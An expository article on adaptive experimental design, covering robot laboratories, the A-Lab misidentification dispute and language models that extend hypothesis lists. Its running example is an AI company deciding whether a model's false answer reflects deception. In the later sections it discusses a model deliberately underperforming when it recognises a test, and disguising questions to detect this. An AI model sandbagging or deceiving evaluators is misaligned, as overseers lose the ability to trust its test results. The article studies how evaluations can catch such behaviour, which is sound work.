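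Working in batches saves time but usually takes more runs. Suppose a model answers truthfully below some level of stakes and falsely from that level up, without noise, and there are 1,023 levels to test. If each run is chosen after seeing the previous result, it can halve the remaining range, so 10 runs are enough to find where the model switches. Being sure of finding that level with runs all fixed in advance would take all 1,023. With 31 runs in parallel, two rounds are enough, because each round divides the remaining range by 32. If a run takes a day, the two rounds take two days and 62 runs, compared with ten days and 10 runs when testing one level at a time. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) describes earlier work that found a similar trade-off between the number of rounds and the quality of the solution for a wider class of problems.

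### Knowing when to stop

An investigator who stops when the next experiment is worth less than it costs may stop too early. It is safer to stop only when no affordable series of experiments is worth running. In the direct test, for example, one run raises the chance of a correct conclusion from 50% to 60%. A second run adds nothing, because it either confirms the first or cancels it out, but a third raises the chance to 64.8%. An investigator who considers only the next run would stop after the first, even if two more together were worth their cost. No series is worth running once even a perfect test would be worth less than the cheapest remaining experiment costs.

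Golovin and colleagues stop testing as soon as every remaining explanation leads to the same answer. The company in the false-answer case could therefore stop without distinguishing ignorance from confusion. But noisy results rarely rule out an explanation completely, so the company would need a threshold, such as its 10% limit on the probability of deception.

Investigators can also set a target and try to reach it with as few resources as possible. Greedy selection has a weaker guarantee here than Golovin and Krause first claimed. Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, constructed a case where greedy selection used at least 1.3 times the resources of the best plan, although the claimed bound implied that greedy selection was optimal. The 63% guarantee for a fixed number of experiments is a separate result.

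If the priors and likelihoods are right, the posterior is valid no matter what rule the researcher used to decide when to stop the series. But a researcher who repeats an ordinary significance test after every run and stops at the first significant result will report too many false effects.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that knowing when to stop is a different skill from asking informative questions, so they rewarded the two separately.

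### The cost of computing a score

Every step of a series requires new scores. For complicated experiments, the standard simulation method from the previous section, called nested Monte Carlo estimation, uses this formula:

EIG ≈ (1/N) Σₙ [log p(yₙ | θₙ) − log((1/M) Σₘ p(yₙ | θₙₘ))]

Here θₙ is one of N explanations drawn from the current probabilities, yₙ is a result simulated from it, and the θₙₘ are M further draws to average over. With N = 10,000 and M = 100, scoring one candidate takes about a million likelihood calculations.

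The estimate is also too high on average, as Rainforth and colleagues explain, so a candidate may look best only because its error is larger. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* allows for such errors by giving each design a probability of being chosen instead of always choosing the one with the top score. For experiments with only a few possible results, *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) derives a more efficient estimate that is computed by going through them all. Another approach is to train an approximation of the overall probabilities once and reuse it, so the amounts of computation in the two stages add instead of multiplying.

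### Greedy, lookahead, learned policy or fixed plan

Greedy selection is the natural default. *Globally-Optimal Greedy Experiment Selection for Active Sequential Estimation* (2024) attributes its popularity to the fact that it needs little computation and is easy to adapt when the task changes. It also often works where the proofs don't apply. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) found that it performed well on many real datasets when choosing which facts to collect before making a prediction. Its flexibility is especially useful in open-ended research, because when a surprising result suggests a new explanation, the agent can add it and score the experiments again.

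Lookahead means scoring whole sequences of experiments. It finds combinations that greedy selection misses, but the number of sequences to score grows very quickly with their length. With 20 candidate experiments and two possible results for each, there are 1,600 two-step sequences of choices and results, and about 100 million five-step ones. The benefit depends on the problem. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, trained language models to choose questions, rewarding some for the information gained over two steps. In a diagnosis task built to need planning, the models rewarded over two steps learned to collect context that was useless at first, and they did much better than models rewarded for one step. The gains were smaller in Twenty Questions. Researchers who can't run a full search can still score a treatment and its control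 as one experiment, which would solve the two-bit problem.

With a learned policy, most of the computation happens before the first experiment. In Deep Adaptive Design, a neural network is trained on simulated series of experiments. For each series, the computer draws an explanation, then the network repeatedly picks an experiment and the computer simulates the result. Training adjusts the network to increase the information gained over the whole series, so it can learn to plan ahead. It then picks each real experiment in milliseconds. Foster and colleagues give the example of a survey that adapts its questions to each participant. Participants don't want to wait between questions, and the same network can serve thousands of them. Rainforth and colleagues report that such policies have also chosen better experiments than greedy methods. But someone has to simulate the experiments realistically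 beforehand, and a new explanation may require retraining. This work is hard to justify for a research project that will run only once.

A fixed plan specifies every experiment at the start. It suits cases where results arrive too late to guide the next choice, or where all the experiments can run at once. The loss from not adapting to results can be modest. Golovin and Krause cite a proof that, when placing sensors that fail independently, the best fixed plan achieves at least 63% of the expected value of the best adaptive one. Researchers can also publish a fixed plan in advance, so that others can check that later experiments weren't chosen to support a favoured conclusion.

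## How laboratory robots choose experiments

Biologists and chemists have built laboratories that use selection rules of this kind. In a closed-loop laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one without human involvement. One of the first worked on a problem small enough for its software to list every hypothesis.

### The yeast robot of 2004

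*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes a robot that worked out what certain yeast genes do. Yeast makes some of the amino acids it needs through a chain of chemical reactions. Enzymes speed up these reactions, and one or more genes encode each enzyme. Deleting one of those genes may break the chain, and the yeast then stops growing unless someone adds a substance that the cell normally makes after that point.

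*Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) gives the example of yeast that doesn't grow without the gene YPR060C. Adding chorismate doesn't restore growth, but adding prephenate, the next substance in the chain, does. The gene therefore seems to be responsible for the step that turns chorismate into prephenate.

Each hypothesis paired a gene with a reaction. The researchers wrote the known reactions into a logic program (King, Young and colleagues, 2005, *The Robot Scientist Project*). The software used this program to find the pairings that fitted the results so far and to predict whether the yeast would grow in each possible experiment.

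Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes how the researchers also narrowed the problem. Of the 16 genes in this part of yeast's chemistry, they kept the eight whose removal stopped growth. They had nine of the 22 substances involved and added one or two at a time, which left 45 mixtures per gene, or 360 experiments. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days, but the team allowed five rounds, or ten days.

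The most expensive substance cost over 900 times as much as the cheapest, so the robot had to weigh price against information. It ran the experiment t with the lowest value of

C(t) + p × C̄ × J(growth) + (1 − p) × C̄ × J(no growth)

Here C(t) is the experiment's cost, p is the probability that the yeast grows, and C̄ is the average cost of the other experiments. J is an estimate of how many more experiments the robot will need after each result. Craven explains that about −log₂ P(h) yes-or-no experiments should be enough to single out a hypothesis h. J is the average of this number, rounded up for each remaining hypothesis, so it is close to the entropy.

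Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely and the other experiments cost 100 on average. A test that costs 10 and separates one hypothesis from the other three scores 10 + 0.75 × 100 × 2 = 160. A test that costs 53 and splits them two against two scores 53 + 100 × 1 = 153. The robot picks the lower score, so it would run the more expensive test. If the other experiments cost only 50 on average, the scores would be 85 and 103, and it would run the cheaper one. The rule is greedy, but each score includes the expected cost of resolving the remaining uncertainty, which keeps the robot from favouring trivial experiments just because they are cheap.

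King and colleagues found that their rule cut costs 3-fold compared with always running the cheapest remaining experiment, and 100-fold compared with choosing at random. Because the genes, substances and robot were the same each time, the savings must have come from the choice of experiments.

Nine graduate computer scientists and biologists also did the task. The robot and the best human performance did not differ significantly in how many rounds they needed to reach a given accuracy. With only nine people, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference, and it did not include how much the experiments cost.

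The robot was rediscovering facts that biologists already knew. For five of the eight genes, the available substances could only narrow the answer to between two and four candidate reactions. The growth test was also unreliable, with about 25% noise, mostly because the robot was not in a sterile room and samples contaminated one another. A person still had to carry the trays to and from the incubator.

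### Adam and Eve

The team then built a more fully automated machine, Adam, to look for facts that nobody knew. In *The Automation of Science*, King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) used it to study orphan enzymes, for which biologists know the reaction but not the gene. People again supplied the model, which now covered about 1,200 genes and 800 substances. Listing hypotheses by logic alone was too inefficient for a model of this size, according to the study's *Supporting Online Material*, so Adam's software used standard biological databases to find genes that might encode each enzyme. It then used the model to predict which added substances would affect the growth of mutant and normal yeast differently.

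Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve hypotheses with no previous evidence passed a significance test at the 5% level. Since growth is only indirect evidence of what an enzyme does, the researchers purified the proteins made from three of the genes and tested them directly. All three had the predicted activity. Six of the 20 hypotheses already had strong support in the literature, but this evidence was missing from Adam's database.

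One of Adam's statistically strongest results was probably wrong. Removing the gene BCY1 changed the yeast's growth in the way expected if the gene encoded the enzyme glutaminase, and a difference that clear would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. But biologists already knew that BCY1 has a different function, which could explain the same change in growth, and the significance test could not distinguish between the two explanations.

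King and colleagues tested whether Adam's conclusions were correct, but did not test whether another rule for choosing experiments would have reached them sooner. They accept that the knowledge Adam produced was modest, though they think the three confirmed genes may solve a 50-year-old puzzle.

The 2005 paper had also proposed a robot for drug design, which would choose compounds from a library using a model that predicts a compound's activity from its structure. The Scientist's *Robo researcher* reported that King's team was building Eve, a robot for drug screening. The hypotheses in this kind of search are about which chemical structures make a compound active, and whoever stocks the library decides which compounds the robot can test.

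### Searching for a better recipe

Many later laboratories optimise a recipe without trying to explain why it works. In 2020, Benjamin Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool used a mobile robot and Bayesian optimisation to search for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to drive a reaction. AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation* notes that the researchers chose the ten variables in the mixture based on their own hypotheses. The software chose each batch based on earlier results. Every batch also included two baseline samples so the researchers could tell whether the process was drifting.

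A language model can propose the recipes. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins using the contents of cells rather than living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that this lowered the cost per gram of protein by 40% compared with the best previous result and produced 27% more protein per litre. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, the work lasted two months and tested more than 36,000 different reaction mixtures. GPT-5 needed about an hour per round to analyse the data and propose new experiments.

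The previous best was another group's published result, so the comparison measures the whole system and can't separate the quality of GPT-5's choices from the effect of testing 36,000 mixtures. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to test another way of choosing mixtures, such as Bayesian optimisation or random choice, with the same equipment and number of reactions, as King and colleagues did in 2004.

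### Replacing the target with a measure of scientific value

At Brookhaven National Laboratory, Carbone and colleagues based their score for understanding a material on the judgement of staff and users of the laboratory's X-ray facility. The goal was to measure every phase, or distinct form of the material, at least once, and to measure more closely where one phase gives way to another. The score for a measurement i is

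U(i) = Σⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ| × exp(−½ (|xᵢ − xⱼ| / dᵢ)²)

where x stands for the settings, such as temperature or composition, y for the result, and dᵢ for the distance to the nearest other measurement. A measurement scores highly if its result differs from those at similar settings. The nearest neighbour has a weight of 0.61, and one twice as far away has a weight of 0.14. As measurements fill in a region, dᵢ shrinks and only very close neighbours count, which keeps the search from dwelling there.

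Besides the simulated X-ray study of four phases, Carbone and colleagues simulated a material with a wavy boundary between two phases. Over 300 repeats, their method again had about a tenth of the error of an evenly spaced grid. They also tried grouping the results and measuring wherever the grouping was most uncertain. That did worse than the grid in the second simulation, and its performance depended on how many groups they told the software to look for.

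The Brookhaven score requires no list of explanations, but noise can make it high even where there is nothing to discover, because neighbouring measurements differ when results vary at random. Such noise would not raise expected information gain, but only because someone has already specified how much noise to expect under each explanation. For noisy data, Carbone and colleagues suggest using a measure of difference that noise does not affect.

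Researchers can also define what counts as valuable during the experiment. DeMarco's *Human-AI coworking* describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that displays its first observations for researchers to vote on. The system uses the votes to determine whether to look for similar data or change direction, and it needs little human input after this initial guidance.

### A-Lab

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tries to make compounds that calculations predict to be stable. Its robots mix and heat powders, then measure the product with X-rays. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) started with predicted compounds missing from a large catalogue of known crystal structures. They removed those with radioactive, very rare or toxic elements, and those whose compositions appeared in two other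 sources. Of the 432 that remained, 146 were predicted to be stable in air, and the team chose 57 of these whose ingredients were easy to get.

For each target, software trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature. If none of them gave a product that was more than half target material, a second program proposed new recipes. It relied on the assumptions that powders tend to react two at a time and that a reaction tends to stall if the intermediate products leave little energy to drive the last step. After a failure, the program identified which pairs had reacted, then searched for ingredients that would avoid those reactions and leave more energy for the last step. For one calcium iron phosphate, the new route left almost ten times as much energy for that step and raised the yield by about 70%.

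The program also recorded the 88 reactions it identified between pairs of substances. If a new recipe produced intermediates that the lab had already seen, the program could infer the rest of the reaction and did not test that recipe at higher temperatures. An experiment whose result is already certain has an expected information gain of zero. These inferences cut the number of recipes to consider by up to 80%.

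In 17 days, A-Lab tried 353 recipes and, by the authors' corrected count, made 36 of the 57 targets. It made 30 of these using only recipes from the published-recipe software. The second program improved the yield for nine targets, including six for which the first recipes had produced none of the target. These gains are measured against the first recipes, so they do not show whether the program chose better follow-up recipes than another rule would have.

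### The dispute over what A-Lab had made

Szymanski and colleagues first published the paper under a title that ended in "novel materials", and reported 41 new compounds out of 58 targets. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected on social media that the analysis had serious problems. According to Chemistry World (2024), Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data to support the claims and agreed that a person could analyse the samples better. He wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reported that the new evidence supported the claim that the compounds contained the right ingredients. This couldn't settle the dispute, because a mixture of known compounds can contain the same elements in the same proportions as a new one.

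Palgrave then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others for a full critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). X-rays scatter from a crystal at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged. To identify a compound, chemists calculate the pattern that a proposed structure should produce, then adjust the structure's details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. Palgrave, Schoop and their colleagues checked the 36 compounds that A-Lab's team had classed as full successes, including two made with human help, and found at least one of four problems in 35 of them.

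| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The fit was too poor to show what the sample was | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were in the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The identification was right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

"Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis" concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials, because it had misidentified most of its products and the ones it had identified correctly were already known.

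The most common problem concerned the order of atoms. In an ordered crystal of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, each metal has its own positions, while in a disordered one the two metals share positions at random. The database behind A-Lab's targets contains only ordered structures, because disorder is hard to calculate. The ordered version of the target Mg₃NiO₄ should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern had no such peak and fitted a disordered material that chemists had studied for years.

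For a compound of tin, antimony and lead, the X-ray pattern could hardly have distinguished the two versions, since tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally. The measurement barely changes the odds between them, just as the neutral question barely helps to tell confusion from deception. Leeman and colleagues argue that the prior odds favour the known compound.

They also criticise the team for looking only for evidence that the target was present when it tested its claims. Because so many materials are already known, a chemist should also check whether known compounds, leftover ingredients or contaminants could explain the same pattern.

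*Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) reports that the journal published a correction in January 2026. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues say that they had meant the materials were new to their prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They then reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36 and classed four as inconclusive. Reviewers checked this work. These 36 are not the same set as the 36 in the critique.

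The two sides disagree less than a reader would expect from their numbers. In the corrected paper, a target counts as made if the product is either the ordered version or a partly disordered one. Szymanski and colleagues can therefore count a known disordered compound as a success when Leeman and colleagues consider it a misidentified material. In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues largely concede the point about novelty. The two sides still disagree about whether the X-ray patterns are good enough to identify the products. The critics called half of the fits they examined too poor. The corrected paper reports that each of the 36 patterns fits satisfactorily only if the target is included.

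The robots could run smoothly through all this because nothing in the loop checked how the software read the patterns. The software used the same readings to determine whether to stop and which reactions had taken place. Running for another month would have produced more results with the same weakness. A-Lab's group has since brought people back in at this step. Dairaghi reports that the group's newer X-ray software flags ambiguous results for an expert. Human experts also validated the automated readings for *The Precursor Genome*, a later A-Lab dataset of 1,035 reactions.

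### What the successes have in common

In each of these laboratories, people defined the space to be searched, which limited what the experiments could reveal. Eleven of A-Lab's 17 failures involved reactions that were too slow. The researchers obtained two more targets by regrinding failed samples by hand and heating them again at higher temperatures. The software could not have tried this because regrinding was not among its options. The researchers also worked out afterwards that A-Lab had failed to make some targets because the stability calculations were wrong, which the software could not have discovered.

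The laboratories could also repeat their tests under nearly the same conditions. When conditions varied, as with the contaminated samples in 2004, the team needed more control samples and could run fewer experiments. The baseline samples at Liverpool served a similar purpose. Without such checks, a selection rule may choose experiments based on changes in the equipment.

The robots got results quickly enough to use them in choosing the next experiment. King's team explained in Scientific American that yeast cells grow quickly and easily, and the 2004 robot could complete a round in two days. A-Lab heated its samples for four hours and scanned each one for eight minutes. If each result had taken months, as results often do when researchers test a new idea, the robots would have had few results to guide their choices.

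Finally, the measured quantity was close to what the researchers wanted to know. In the GPT-5 project, the cost of a gram of protein was both the measurement and the goal. Yeast growth is less direct evidence of a gene's function, but King and colleagues could check Adam's conclusions by testing purified proteins. A-Lab's X-ray patterns were fairly good evidence of what a powder mostly consisted of but poor evidence that it was new, which also depended on what other chemists had already made. A false answer under pressure is also indirect evidence of deception, and alignment researchers have no equivalent of the purified-protein tests to check their conclusion.

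## Listing explanations when no complete list exists

A-Lab's database contained only ordered crystals, so its software left out the possibility that a product was a disordered version of one of them. An investigator who lists the possible reasons for a false answer can also leave one out. The calculations will still run and the probabilities will still add up to one, so neither will show that a reason is missing.

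### A fourth explanation for the false answer

Suppose the model answers the neutral question falsely. If the list of explanations includes only ignorance, confusion and deception, the probability of deception falls to 4%, and the company releases the model.

But a model might do badly on purpose when it recognises a test, for example to hide what it knows. If it took the neutral question for a test, it would answer falsely about as often as an ignorant model. Suppose the investigator gives this explanation a prior of 0.1 and scales the other three down so that all four sum to 1.

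| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of a false answer | After one false answer | After many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Confusion | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Deception | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

If a model that hides its knowledge is as harmful as a deceptive one, the probability of a harmful explanation is now 20%. The expected utility of releasing the model is then −1, compared with +0.6 under the shorter list.

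Asking again doesn't help, because ignorance and underperformance predict the same answers, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them at 4.5 to 1 however many times the investigator asks. With the shorter list, a second false answer would lower the probability of deception to 0.5% and a third to 0.05%, so the investigator would feel safer each time. With the longer list, the probability of a harmful explanation is still 18.4% after the second false answer and levels off at 18.2%.

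The omission also affects which experiment the investigator runs next. Suppose the investigator could hide the question in an ordinary drafting task, with no sign of a test. An ignorant model would still answer falsely nine times in ten, but a model that underperforms only in tests might answer correctly eight times in ten. The other two explanations make the same predictions as for the neutral question. The scores after the first false answer are as follows.

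| Next experiment | Bits, three explanations | Bits, four explanations | Value, three explanations | Value, four explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the neutral question | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Disguise the question | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

With three explanations on the list, the two experiments have identical scores, so disguising the question seems like wasted effort. When a fourth is added, only the disguised question is useful to the company. A false answer to it would lower the probability of a harmful explanation to 5%, and the company could then release the model. This assumes that the model doesn't see through the disguise.

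### Closed and open lists

In 1994 the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith sorted problems by how the truth relates to M, the list of candidate models. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) gives their definitions. In an M-closed problem, one of the candidates produced the data, though researchers don't know which. In an M-complete problem, a true model exists but is not on the list, perhaps because it is too complicated to use. In an M-open problem, researchers cannot write down the true model. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) lists possible reasons, including conceptual difficulty and lack of time or expertise. Statisticians don't entirely agree on the boundary between M-complete and M-open problems, according to *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024).

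The yeast robot of 2004 treated its list of possible explanations as complete. That assumption fails in the false-answer case, because the investigator can add underperformance to the list once somebody thinks of it but cannot say what else is missing.

An open list leads to misspecification, where the true explanation is absent or makes different predictions from those assigned to it. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) defines this for a model f(ξ, θ), which predicts the response to an experiment ξ from unknown parameters θ. The model is misspecified if no value of θ reproduces the true response. By this definition, misspecification can depend on which experiments the researcher considers. If the AI model really is underperforming, the three original explanations can still account for the answers to every neutral question, because ignorance predicts the right rate of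 false answers. They fail only when the researcher includes the disguised question.

Updating by Bayes' rule does not reveal that a list of explanations is incomplete. As results accumulate, probability moves to the listed candidate closest to the truth, meaning the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), where p is the true probability of each result and q is the candidate's. The divergence measures how much better the true probabilities predict the results than the candidate's do, in average bits per result.

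For example, suppose the model knows the figure, but randomness in its choice of words means it answers correctly only six times in ten, and it gets 12 of 20 neutral questions right. An ignorant model would be expected to get about two right, and a confused or deceptive one about 18. Each correct answer multiplies the odds against ignorance by nine and each wrong one divides them by nine, so 12 correct and eight wrong answers bring the odds to 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. The investigator would be almost certain that the model had been confused or deceptive, even though a model of either kind would get 12 or fewer right only about once in 2,400 series of 20 questions.

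*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) discusses the objection that it is odd to use Bayes' rule here, because doing so assigns a probability to each model on a list even though we know that none of them is true. A common response is to treat the probabilities as weights for combining predictions, which can improve forecasts even if every model is wrong. Researchers can also estimate how well a model predicts by testing it on data held back from fitting, without having to specify the true model. This works for predicting more data of the same kind. After ten thousand neutral questions, the investigator could forecast the answer to the next neutral question very well, but the company needs to know what the AI model will do when nobody is testing it.

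### Designing experiments from a wrong list

A wrong list of explanations does more damage when researchers also use it to choose experiments. Rainforth and colleagues explain that Bayesian methods represent uncertainty within a model but not about whether the model is right. In the worst cases, an adaptive method keeps choosing similar experiments, and the poor dataset it collects doesn't lead it to try different ones. Rainforth and colleagues know of only a few practical ways to reduce this risk.

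Expected information gain becomes hard to interpret when the model is wrong. It measures how much a researcher can expect to learn about the true parameter value, and *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (2023) points out that a wrong model has no such value. One fix is to measure information about the best-fitting value instead. A more general fix is to replace the likelihood with a loss function, which measures how badly each parameter value fits the data without describing how the data arise. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) tests such a method, which performed about as well as the standard one when the model was right and tended to do better when the model was wrong.

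*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* treats the problem as a game against nature. The researcher looks for the way of picking experiments that works best in the worst case, where the true process is whichever one makes the experiments least useful within a set distance of the assumed model. Somebody has to set that distance, and a small one protects only against predictions that are slightly off. Under the shorter list, a model that seems ignorant should answer the disguised question correctly one time in ten, but an underperforming model would do so eight times in ten. A distance large enough to allow for that difference would probably make most experiments look nearly worthless.

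### Unconceived alternatives

Philosophers of science discuss a broader version of this problem. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the ones they accepted. Votsis notes in a review that Stanford considers this a more serious threat to belief in scientific theories than the better-known threats. Such failures threaten any argument by elimination, in which a scientist rules out the rivals and accepts what is left. *Author-meets-critics* (2008) describes Stanford's case as combining the older arguments that data can fit several theories and that scientists have abandoned many theories they once believed.

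*Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* reports that Stanford attributes the failure to human minds, which he thinks are poorly suited to thinking of every possible theory. Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith replied in 2008 that his historical evidence does not show that science as a whole misses the relevant alternatives. Every alternative in the historical record is one that somebody eventually thought of.

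That reply is less comforting for a company with a release date, because it doesn't help the company if somebody thinks of underperformance two years later. But the possible reasons for one false figure are probably fewer and easier to imagine than the rivals to a fundamental theory of matter. A second group of researchers may also find what the first one missed, as Google DeepMind's researchers did when they revisited the shutdown tests.

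### Letting a language model extend the list

A language model can suggest dozens of explanations in a minute, but it may misjudge how well each one fits. Several systems from 2026 therefore use a language model to propose explanations and a Bayesian calculation to weigh them.

*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drug that slows down an enzyme. The drug may compete with the molecule the enzyme acts on, or it may attach elsewhere on the enzyme. Formulas for the two mechanisms can fit the first measurements equally well, but they predict different reaction rates once a scientist adds a large amount of that molecule. The paper's system repeatedly searches for formulas that fit the data and for experiments where those formulas predict different results.

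1. Claude Opus 5.5 sees two to four measurements and proposes 12 formulas with unknown constants.
2. A numerical program estimates the constants and calculates each formula's evidence, Z = ∫ P(data | constants) P(constants) d(constants).
3. The program keeps up to 12 formulas with the most evidence. It gives each a probability equal to its share of the total.
4. It runs the experiment with the highest expected information gain about the formula and its constants together.
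5. It refits the formulas and shows Claude their probabilities and where their predictions went wrong. Claude proposes three more, and the loop returns to the second step.

The evidence averages over all the values that the constants might take, so a flexible formula that could have fitted almost anything scores lower than a simpler one that fits equally well. The information gain in the fourth step is the information the result would give about which formula is right plus the information it would give about the constants within each formula.

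Yuh and colleagues tested the system on four sets of simulated problems, covering enzyme reactions, ecological and statistical processes, forces, and invented physical laws. On three of the sets, they hid the variable names and task description so that Claude had to rely on the numbers. The comparison methods included Claude predicting results directly and LLM-AutoSciLab, an agent that picks experiments for which its candidate formulas predict different results. The Bayesian system had the lowest final error on all four sets. It also recovered exact formulas on all four, while LLM-AutoSciLab did so only for enzymes. In one run, Claude did not add the true formula, 1 − e^(−kx), to the list until the ninth measurement.

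Yuh and colleagues tested the weighing step separately. They put the true formula on a list with 11 of Claude's proposals and supplied 20 measurements. Claude picked the true formula in 172 of 217 runs (79.3%), and the evidence calculation picked it in 184 (84.8%). The calculation did better than Claude on ecological and statistical problems (17 correct out of 27, compared with 5) but worse on the invented physical laws (55 out of 70, compared with 63). Claude's direct predictions had 4.7 times the error of predictions from the formula with the most evidence. These results support having Claude propose formulas and the calculation weigh them, but the true formula was already on the list, so the test doesn't measure how well Claude supplies a missing one.

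A fixed notation also limits the search. In 12 of the 84 main runs, the true formula needed a function the system was not allowed to use, and Yuh and colleagues excluded those runs when counting exact recoveries.

Murphy's Model Discovery Agent comes closer to testing whether an agent can fill gaps in its list of explanations. It starts with nine textbook formulas for enzyme reactions and up to 12 proposals from GPT-5.6 Luna. As measurements come in, it checks the median relative error of the leading formula. If the error is too large, the agent gives the language model information on where the current formulas fail, and the model generates six more. The agent then weights each formula by an approximation to its evidence and measures where the formulas' predictions disagree most.

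Murphy used 57 simulated reactions, of which nine followed a textbook formula and 48 combined several mechanisms. A run passed if its typical error, on a logarithmic scale, was below 0.05 under new conditions. Murphy's agent passed 74.9% of runs after 20 measurements and 78.4% after 25, while LLM-AutoSciLab passed 15.8% at both points. Murphy also tested a version of the agent limited to the nine textbook formulas. For reactions that followed one of them, both versions always passed after 15 measurements, so being able to extend the list did no visible harm. For the other 48, it raised the pass rate by 39.6 percentage points. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the initial proposals from that of the later ones.

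In a test on 12 reactions, choosing the experiments also cut the agent's error after 15 measurements to about a third of its error with random experiments.

The agent can still settle on the wrong formula. In one reaction, the rate rose as a power of the concentration. The agent failed the test after 15 measurements, preferring a formula in which the rate levels off, while LLM-AutoSciLab found a power law and passed. The language model also sets limits on the constants after seeing the data. This is a problem because narrow limits around values that already fit will raise a formula's evidence without making it more likely to be true. Murphy suggests fixing the limits beforehand, or judging a new proposal's limits only on later measurements. The same precaution makes sense for explanations in words, because an explanation written to fit a transcript will fit it even if it is wrong.

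Researchers usually state alignment hypotheses in words rather than formulas. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) pairs each verbal hypothesis with a short Python program that makes its predictions. Shorter descriptions get higher priors. After each result, a language model revises the hypotheses, and the system reweights them by how well their programs fit all the results so far, drops improbable ones and duplicates probable ones. This is a form of sequential Monte Carlo. The language model also suggests experiments, and the system runs the one with the highest expected information gain over its current hypotheses.

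Piriyakulkij and colleagues wanted to model how people learn, so they compared the system with human participants. On 250 puzzles about rules for transforming lists of numbers, the system made five proposals per example and matched human accuracy much better than an earlier system that searched up to 500,000 programs. They also used Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of coloured shapes to discover a hidden rule. After seven rounds of experiments, the system's mistakes resembled people's more closely than the mistakes of a Bayesian model designed for that data did.

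The system also shares people's weakness of being swayed by the order of examples. People who first see 30, 31 and 33 tend to conclude that the category is numbers around 30, and they stick to this even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39, which are all multiples of three. If 31 comes late in the series, they settle on multiples of three and ignore it. The system did the same. An ideal Bayesian reasoner with a complete list of explanations would reach the same conclusion in either order. Reproducing this habit is a success for a model of human learning, but a research agent with it could let its first few results decide which explanations it ever considers.

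A language model may also propose mostly what its training data contain. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, tested this in five simulated worlds, each with about five unfamiliar laws. One agent proposed hypotheses and experiments, another chose among them, and a third carried out the chosen experiments. The system found all five laws of the chemistry world with GPT-5.5, but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In ecology, physics and genetics, it found at most three of the five laws with either model. These results are the best of three attempts, and Rowstron and Chadha did not deduct points for false laws. Newer models may well do better, since scores had risen sharply over the preceding six months.

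Underperformance is an easier explanation to list because researchers have written about it, so a language model could readily suggest it. It is harder to weigh, because "the model is hiding what it knows" predicts a result only after somebody has decided how such a model would behave, whereas a formula predicts a number for every experiment.

### Experiments described in words

Agents also describe their experiments in words, and one description may fit several experiments. "Ask the model again without pressure" could mean repeating the neutral question or disguising it. With three explanations on the list, the ambiguity doesn't matter because both versions score 0.21 bits. With four, repeating the question scores 0.18 bits and disguising it scores 0.35, so the instruction has no single score until somebody decides which experiment it means. Only the disguised version has any value to the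 company.

Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Informative Actions*, call the experiments that an instruction allows its reading set. They score an instruction by averaging over this set:

Score = average of (information / cost, or 0 if over budget) / (information / cost of the best affordable experiment)

In 30 invented research problems, an agent had to find out which of six components had improved a model. Each experiment removed some components and repeated each condition between two and twelve times, which gave 693 possible designs per problem. The cost of an experiment rose with each component removed and each repeat.

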